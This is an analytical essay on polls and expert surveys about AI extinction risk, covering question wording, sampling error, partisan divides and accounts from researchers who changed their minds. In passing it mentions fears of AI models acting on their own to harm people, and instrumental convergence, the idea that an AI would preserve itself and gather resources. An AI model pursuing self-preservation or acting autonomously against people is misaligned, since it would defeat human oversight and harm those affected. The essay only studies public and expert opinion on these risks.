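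"Concerned" is the hardest of the three words to interpret. Some people report how much they worry, taking into account how likely they think the event is, while others report how bad it would be if it happened. Quinnipiac also asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and it is easier to be concerned about a potential threat than to expect extinction.

*Politico* offered a scale, so its headline figure depends on where one draws the line. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives part of the scale. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) gives most of the rest. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its figures match the American reports where they overlap. Together they imply these answers:

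- Almost certain: 17%
- Significant risk: 20%
- Moderate risk: 26%
- Small risk: 15%
- No risk: 7%
- No answer: 15%

The 63% is the sum of the first three. An editor could have reported just as accurately that 78% saw some risk, or that 37% saw a significant risk or worse. Other outlets then used stronger wording. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described the result as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described it as terror, although people who chose "moderate risk" had not reported either.

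The key word in the question doesn't explain all the differences between polls. The Argument also asked what was "likely", but its figure of 27% is about half of Yahoo/YouGov's. It polled registered voters, not all adults, and asked about extinction. In 2023 YouGov put both kinds of question to the public and found almost the same share concerned that AI would end humanity (46%) as calling it likely (44%). The rest of the question, the choice of answers and the way pollsters find people can therefore matter as much as the key word. Quinnipiac's interviewers, for example, telephone people at random, while YouGov draws on people who have signed up to take surveys online.

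The 2023 survey also shows why a high figure means little without a comparison. YouGov ranked nine possible causes of extinction by how many people thought each likely, and AI came seventh. Nuclear weapons came first, at 70%, and a quarter of Americans thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

People's answers can also be inconsistent. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. Anyone who fears that AI will do this should also fear that a technology will, so the figure should be at least as high as the one for AI. But it was lower than the 46% recorded for AI in 2023, perhaps because a named danger is easier to imagine.

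Which age group seems most worried about AI can depend on the question. The campaign group AIPI (2026) found that concern rose with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. But in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, reported by Semafor, younger adults were gloomier, with nearly half of those under 30 saying that AI does more harm than good.

### How large a change has to be

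The safest way to measure change is to repeat the same question in the same way, but Our World in Data points out that long series of comparable questions about AI are rare.

Even then, small changes may be due to chance. A margin of error of 3.5 points means that about 95 in 100 such polls would land within 3.5 points of the result from asking everyone. Two polls may be off in opposite directions, so the margin for the change between them is larger, at √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. A change has to be about that large before chance is an unlikely explanation. For members of a party that makes up a third of each sample, the margin is about 6 points in each poll, so their opinion has to move by more than 8 points.

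Pollsters can measure change more precisely by interviewing the same people twice, because anyone who is unusually gloomy about AI is then in both samples. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center did this for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 of them took part both times. If the two rounds are treated as separate samples, the changes on the main questions have margins of error of up to 4.9 points. Following individuals reduces the largest margin to about 3.7 points.

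| Repeated question | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) | +19 |
| YouGov: conservatives concerned about the same | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) | −1 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: same question | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
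| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41.9% (Feb–March 2026) | 39.5% (June–July 2026) | −2.4 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% (Feb–March 2026) | 67.9% (June–July 2026) | +2.5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: opposed to new data centres nearby | 48.9% (Feb–March 2026) | 60.6% (June–July 2026) | +11.8 |

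Three of these changes are too large to be due to chance: the rise among liberals, Quinnipiac's rise up to March 2026 and the opposition to data centres. Part of Quinnipiac's rise came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4 points.

Quinnipiac also asked about different concerns in its two 2026 polls. In March, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general, and in September 73% were concerned about AI and human survival, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern fell. Only the question about daily life allows a fair comparison, and the answers to it barely changed.

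The Annenberg result complicates the theory that anger about data centres helped Coxon's warning to spread. Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country did not rise. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, similarly thinks that fear of AI and opposition to data centres are separate. Brodeur and colleagues had found in an experiment that reading about AI's electricity use made people gloomier about AI's effect on humanity, but that effect may be too small to appear in a national poll.

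### September 2026 as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event exposes some people to a message and not others, roughly as a researcher would by random assignment. The warnings of September 2026 look like a candidate because they came suddenly. Coxon resigned on 8 September and Amodei published his essay on 12 September. *Politico*'s pollster questioned people from 13 to 15 September, so its poll shows opinion just after both. Measuring a change in opinion would also require answers to the same question from a week or two before, and those are missing.

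Quinnipiac's question about daily life comes closest to measuring the warnings' effect. The answers suggest they had none, but Quinnipiac's earlier poll was in March, and a warning about extinction needn't change what people expect from AI at work or at school. YouGov asks about extinction, but its series has one figure from 2023 and one from September 2026, so we can't tell whether liberals became more worried that month or in the three years before.

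Polls about the speed of AI are more frequent, though the pollsters worded their questions differently:

| Date | Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Axios Harris | Companies should build AI slowly and get it right | 77% |
| February 2026 | Pew | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| May 2026 | Economist/YouGov | AI is developing too fast | 71% |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

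The figures come from Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

The Pew and AP-NORC polls can't reliably show whether opinion changed between February and September. Their overall figures suggest no change, but 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while almost everyone gave AP-NORC an opinion. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75%, which would mean a fall of about 10 points by September. The table does show that most Americans wanted AI to go more slowly long before the heads of AI companies asked for it.

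Other opinions were already souring:

- Semafor reports that the share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026.
- According to TechSpot's *Pew survey*, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in June 2026, compared with 64% two years earlier.
- In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in 2026.
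- Fox News found 63% of voters very or extremely worried in December 2025, up 7 points in two years.

If a measure is already rising, a poll taken after a warning will usually give a higher figure than one taken before it, even if the warning had no effect. Not every measure was rising, though. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned". Thirteen months later, YouGov (2026) got the same two figures.

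The warnings also followed the summer's security incidents, visible improvements in AI models and the jump in opposition to data centres. They came during the campaign for the November midterms, and Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres were prominent in major races.

British polling provides a rough check on the effect of the campaign. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain in the same month, after the same warnings. Britain had no midterms, so an American campaign is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But Britons had also heard about the Hugging Face breach and were using the same models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the speakers from the effect of the events they were discussing.

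The speakers can take credit for getting pollsters to ask about the danger. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and *Politico* and CBS News also ran polls on the danger within days. The speakers may also deserve some credit for being believed. According to Landymore, only 26% of the people in *Politico*'s poll thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. That is surprisingly low, since 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in those same leaders. The warnings may have gained credibility by seeming to go against the speakers' interests, like the convicted criminal's case for tougher courts.

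We can't attribute all of the 63% or 73% to the speakers, because nobody knows how people would have answered those questions in August. The speakers may still have raised both figures by several points. Anyone who was polling that week could find out more by comparing people interviewed before 8 September with similar people interviewed after it. A third round of the Annenberg panel would be better still, because the center already has two sets of answers from most panel members. It doesn't appear to have published one, and the second round ended on 19 July, seven weeks before Coxon resigned.

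### Whether the parties are moving apart

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* contains the clearest sign of political division. In 2023 conservatives were more concerned than liberals, by 45% to 42%. By September 2026 liberals were more concerned, by 61% to 44%. If each poll included about 300 liberals, chance could explain a change of roughly 8 points among them, but not the 19-point rise.

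Other surveys have found little or no division. Clearer Thinking found that politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue". The results differ partly because researchers count different levels of concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but only 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

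The partisan gap is less consistent on extinction itself. In *Politico*'s poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The 17% who thought extinction almost certain were evenly divided between the two groups.

Warnings may now work as elite cues, with people taking their view of the danger from politicians they trust. Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wants to "pump the brakes" until there are rules. Voters who follow such signals would move apart, which is consistent with the divergence between liberals and conservatives.

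But the timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because Democrats were already much more worried than Republicans in March, six months before the September warnings. If conservatives were taking their view from Trump, one might also expect them to have become less worried, but they didn't. His reassurance may have prevented a rise in worry, but a poll can't show that. Republicans have also heard conflicting messages, since Steve Bannon and Ted Cruz both sounded alarmed.

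Another possibility is that people worry more about a technology when their opponents are in charge of it. In spring 2023, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters agreed that AI could threaten humanity, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered by Business Insider. *Politico*'s figures three years later show the reverse pattern. The questions differed, and two polls are weak evidence. But unlike the elite-cue explanation, this one predicts that the gap should shrink or reverse if a Democrat wins the presidency, even if nobody's message changes.

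Naming politicians in a poll question about AI can widen the gap between parties. In the spring round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. The center also asked whether Harris would have done a better job of regulating it than Trump, and 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points.

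Advocates have long feared that AI would become a partisan issue, as climate change did. Gallup found in 1998 that slightly under half of both Republicans and Democrats believed the effects of global warming had begun. Ten years later, about three-quarters of Democrats believed it, but only about four in ten Republicans did. YouGov's polls on AI show a similar pattern so far, with one party's figure rising and the other's staying flat.

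The comparison is much weaker on policy. By early summer, 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Opposition to local data centres rose in both parties, from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Two-thirds of Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, but Ortutay and Sanders report that few think either party is better at handling it.

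### Slower, but not stopped

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon resigned, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Quinnipiac's poll found something similar. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% of respondents chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Together they make up 77% of respondents, but only the 30% wanted anything like a pause.

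Support for restraint depends a great deal on what the question offers and what it says restraint would cost:

| Poll | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | A pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | A pause, because AI is already advanced enough | 48% |
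| *Politico*, September 2026 | Safer AI, even if America falls behind other countries | 43% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | A stop until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% |

The Future of Life Institute (2025) campaigns for such a pause, and it worded its question so that the pause would end in safety. *Politico* made people choose between pausing and continuing, and 31% preferred continuing. Quinnipiac offered a milder option, and most people who wanted restraint chose it. None of these figures is the true level of support for a pause, because most people have probably never had to decide exactly what they mean by one.

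The 43% is especially useful to legislators because the question included a drawback that opponents will certainly mention. Another 37% would rather accept the risk to keep America in the lead. Even so, competition with China is a lower priority than the debate in Washington might suggest. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half told the same pollsters that competing with China was highly important.

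The parties also differ more on a pause than in how worried they are about AI in general. In *Politico*'s poll, 58% of Harris voters supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Slightly fewer Trump voters, 40%, wanted to continue building powerful AI for its benefits.

People may also support a ban mainly because nobody has offered them anything else. AIPI found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when respondents could choose standards instead. Only 6% wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. AIPI wants regulation, so it has an interest in showing that people prefer standards to bans. However, an opponent of regulation could easily repeat the test with different alternatives.

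## Finding out whether experts changed their minds

National polls include very few people who build AI, so they can't show whether the warnings persuaded the field. That depends on whether expert opinion changed and, if so, whether the arguments or the famous names changed it. Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, and more of them thought safety research deserves priority. But their typical estimate of the chance of extinction stayed the same, at least until late 2023.

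### Three surveys in seven years

AI Impacts, which also tested the eleven short arguments on the public, ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 of people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the two later rounds and compares them with the first.

For the main question, respondents assumed that unaided machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

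| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave it at least a 10% chance | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Want safety research to have more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

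The expected date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months. Chance doesn't explain the second shift, and the change in who received the survey probably doesn't either. The 2022 survey went to authors at two conferences and the 2023 survey to authors at five conferences and a journal, but the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences answered much like the rest. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

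The pause letter, the 22-word statement on extinction and Hinton's departure from Google came between the two surveys. Researchers' estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not rise, as they should have if these events had frightened them. The median stayed at 5%, the mean fell, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance dropped by ten points, about twice as much as chance could easily explain. The warnings may have stopped the estimates from falling further.

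Support for safety research rose, but nearly all the increase came before 2022. This timing fits the idea that papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made the subject respectable, though language models also improved a lot in those years.

Each round used a new sample, so the series can't show that any individual changed their mind. Even the steady median may be partly luck. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey by other researchers, in which 524 people who had published at the same two conferences gave the extremely bad outcome a median probability of only 2%.

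### Objections to the questions and the funders

In early 2024 Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints about the 2023 round. Tom Dietterich, who had sat on the sceptical panel of 2009, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't say how AI was supposed to cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

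Dietterich's point about the assumption matters for the 5% in the table. A respondent who sees a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, puts the overall risk at 2.5%. But the survey also asked three random groups about extinction without stating that assumption, giving each group a different version of the question, and the medians were 5%, 10% and 5%.

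Those three answers are inconsistent. The version with a median of 10% asked about extinction, or something comparably bad, caused by humans' inability to control AI. One of the versions with a median of 5% asked about the same outcome from AI advances of any kind. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome, so the first probability can't be higher than the second.

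Dates were just as sensitive to wording. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. The date also moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task. Any single figure therefore deserves little trust. The 13-year shift is more reliable because the questions were nearly identical in both rounds.

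Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered the critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few people can have quit when extinction came up. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote their views on it.

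This deals with enthusiasts who were keen to answer, but not with people who didn't answer, like Dietterich. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of non-respondents would have said the same, the median for everyone invited would have been below 5%. A ten-point gap between respondents and non-respondents is quite possible. It would lower the median, but about half the field would still put the risk at 5% or more.

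One objection is that AI Impacts has taken grants from funders linked to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy. Grace replies that money for this work was easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went on paying participants about $50 each, which reduces bias. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion of cheating, but it doesn't address Ahmed's subtler concern that funders influence which questions researchers ask.

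Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. The questions also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated what the respondents had said.

### What researchers name when nobody prompts them

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, about 3% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

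O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology. They also criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters. Grace, in turn, criticises their survey for its low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey. The 4,260 people whose responses they analysed were about 4% of those they had emailed.

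Both results can be true at once. Suppose a thousand researchers each see a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and a 90% chance that it will flood elections with lies. Their median estimate for extinction would be 5%, but if a survey asked for their one biggest worry, most of them might well name the lies, and hardly anyone would mention extinction. They could still think the risk of extinction was worth guarding against.

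The 2023 AI Impacts survey had similar results. It listed eleven worrying scenarios, and 86% of respondents said false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario. In the same survey, 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Evidently many researchers think that the public debate is confused and that the risk is not negligible.

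The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes reading and coding thousands of them by hand, and notes that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The team counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, because one answer could count in several categories. That would put the combined group slightly ahead of malicious use. But the team's categories for harmful or careless use add up to nearly 25%, so the advocates' concern would still be a minority one.

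Advocates should therefore not cite the 5% as evidence that researchers are preoccupied with extinction, nor should critics cite the 3% as evidence that researchers dismiss it.

### Opinion in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has an advantage over the other surveys because it asks the same people some of its questions more than once. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, its members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average rating rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more.

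The panel also forecast when AI would outperform strong professionals (those at the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that this had happened. Conditional on that agreement, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Reports of these dates can easily leave out this condition, but combining the experts' two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

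The difference between the panel's 2050 and the 2023 survey's 2047 does not show that experts became more cautious, because the panel answered a different question and includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers. It also answered before the Hugging Face breach and the September warnings.

A newer result concerns policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Earlier surveys had found less support for restraint:

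- **2023:** AI Impacts asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic. Slower progress appealed to 35%, faster progress to 39% and the current speed to 27%.
- **2024:** In the University College London survey, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025).
- **2026:** More than half wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work.

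The direction is plausible, since employees of the leading companies had asked for something similar in July. But each survey asked a different question. Somebody happy with the current speed in 2024 could have opposed going "as quickly as possible" without wanting to slow down. Anyone citing the November figure should first find out who ran the survey, how many researchers they invited and how many answered. Until then, the figure is a reason to look further, but it can't show how far the field has moved.

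These sources contain no comparable recent figure for extinction risk. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024 but was still promising the results in October 2025. The best evidence on what researchers think about that risk therefore predates almost everything that alarmed the public in 2026.

### Whether explanation persuades researchers

Many advocates believe that sceptical researchers just haven't encountered the arguments. Field found some support for this among the 111 AI researchers and engineers who took the 2025 survey. Respondents rated their familiarity with terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, and 63% had never heard of that term or had heard only the name. Those who knew least about such ideas tended to be least concerned. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning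 methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety than from disagreement. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may have come first. Familiarity and worry can also have a common cause, such as a friend or supervisor who works on safety and passes on both the vocabulary and their own fears.

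The sample makes this more likely. About one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship that trains people in AI safety. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. A group of about ten people who know all the terms and hold such distinct views can produce much of a correlation even if no sceptic was persuaded. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23²).

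A sceptic could use the same data to make the reverse argument, which would be no better than Field's. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so the sceptic could infer that a course in statistics might ease their worry.

Reading the extracts Field provided did not significantly change respondents' opinions, but the groups were too small for the result to be conclusive. The larger AI Impacts dataset suggests that familiarity makes only a modest difference. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of risk than those who had thought little about them.

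Researchers can also accept an argument without acting on it. The AI Impacts surveys summarised Stuart Russell's warning that a highly advanced AI would follow its instructions literally, even where people had meant something else. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and ratings were higher than in 2016. Yet respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, which matters more to an advocate trying to recruit researchers than how important they consider the problem.

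A better test would be to offer a short course on AI safety to a hundred sceptical researchers, choose fifty of them at random to take it first, and compare the two groups' views before the others start.

### Company staff and academics

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each, about AI that improves itself. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In a later summary, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) writes that company researchers worry more about automating their own job than any other.

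The groups disagreed about how close this was. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. For example, one PhD student doubted that language models could come up with the rare idea that changes a field, since even experts struggle to recognise such an idea in advance.

Each side had an explanation for the other's views. People from the companies said they had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections turn out to be false. One found it "ironic" that academics seemed less informed than many politicians. Sceptics answered that companies depend on investors, so they have reason to exaggerate. Academics described a culture shaped by decades of broken promises about AI, where criticism shows that you know your subject. One PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence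 explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

By the definition used here, the claim had become respectable in the companies by 2025 but not in every university department. In 2026 it gained ground among academics too, when ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted a workshop on AI that improves itself.

Participants said that people around them mostly thought as they did, and company staff said their leaders encouraged these discussions. Colleagues may therefore shape what researchers believe. But several participants also said that "deep believers" leave universities for the companies. If believers move and sceptics stay, views in the two places will diverge even if nobody changes their mind. Separating the two explanations would require questioning researchers before they move to a company and again a year later.

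The interviews are better evidence of why experts hold their views than of how common those views are. Of the 182 people the team invited, 25 agreed, ten of whom came through personal contacts or recommendations. One of the interviewers, David Krueger, wrote the memoir of early resistance to warnings about AI and is not neutral, though the team sought out people who disagreed.

### What converts say changed their minds

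Surveys show that experts' opinions changed but not why, so it makes sense to ask those who changed their minds. They mostly cite new capabilities, sometimes arguments, and only occasionally the example of peers.

Geoffrey Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more. Models such as GPT-4 changed his mind. They had far fewer connections than a human brain but stored far more facts than any person knows, so he thought they might have a better way of learning. He also argued that a thousand copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it with all the others at once, while people have to teach each other slowly.

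Yoshua Bengio gave a similar reason, the unexpected acceleration of AI. In July 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He had accepted years earlier, according to Krueger's memoir, that a few people should work on AI risk, but by 2023 he found it more urgent.

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about how soon powerful AI would arrive. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Patel interviews researchers for a living but isn't one himself. His change of view was about speed and doesn't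 by itself imply a greater fear of catastrophe.

Sam Altman's position changed in July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. He had signed the statement on extinction three years before, so he already accepted that the risk deserved attention. But according to Axios, he described the breach as the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said it had made OpenAI pause its own model training. He later told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" itself against new capabilities.

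The comments under *Pacing the Frontier* include all three kinds of reason. Dawn Song pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Laura Weidinger argued, without mentioning extinction, that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. Stephanie Chan wrote of being surprised by the pace of progress every few months "no matter how often I update my predictions", and added that prominent leaders such as Demis Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down. These are reasons for signing, though, and some signatories may have held the same views for years.

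The effects of new capabilities and new arguments are hard to separate, because a capability alarms only people who have a reason to connect it with danger. In 2023 thousands of researchers saw the same models as Hinton and Bengio. As a group they brought their timelines forward by 13 years, but their median estimate of the risk of disaster did not change. Perhaps Hinton and Bengio took the arguments more seriously, or perhaps most of their colleagues already had a 5% risk in mind and saw no reason to raise it.

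### How far to trust these accounts

Dated records can confirm that someone changed their mind. Hinton and Bengio had both played down the risk in public before 2023, so neither could have made up the change afterwards. But the records don't show why they changed, and people are poor judges of what influenced them. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the rightmost pair, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position.

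Experts who changed their minds also have a motive to leave out their peers' influence. Scientists gain respect by saying that evidence persuaded them, and lose it by admitting that they felt safe to worry once their friends did. If the theory of the respectability cascade is right, peers matter a great deal and few people will admit it. The timing doesn't show whether evidence or peers mattered more either, because Hinton and Bengio spoke out within weeks of each other and of GPT-4's release.

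Bengio also gave a reason to distrust his earlier opinion. In an August 2023 essay, he wrote that AI researchers want to feel good about their work, which makes it hard for them to accept that it could be dangerous. This is plausible, but anyone who changes their mind can say something similar about their old view. For example, a safety researcher who stopped worrying could say that their job had depended on being worried.

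Another problem with relying on famous converts is that researchers who become slightly less concerned about AI rarely make the news, while pioneers who come to fear it do. Yet between 2022 and 2023 the average estimate of the risk of disaster fell, and 11% of the expert panel came to expect a clearly smaller impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. A collection of conversions in one direction can't show whether experts as a group are becoming more or less worried, or why.

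The panel could provide a better answer, because its members explain their forecasts in writing when they make them, before they know whether they will change their minds. Researchers who didn't know which way each member's forecast had moved could read the explanations from both rounds and mark every mention of a new capability, an argument or another person's opinion. If peers mattered more than the converts admit, members whose forecasts rose should mention other people's views more often in the second round than in the first.
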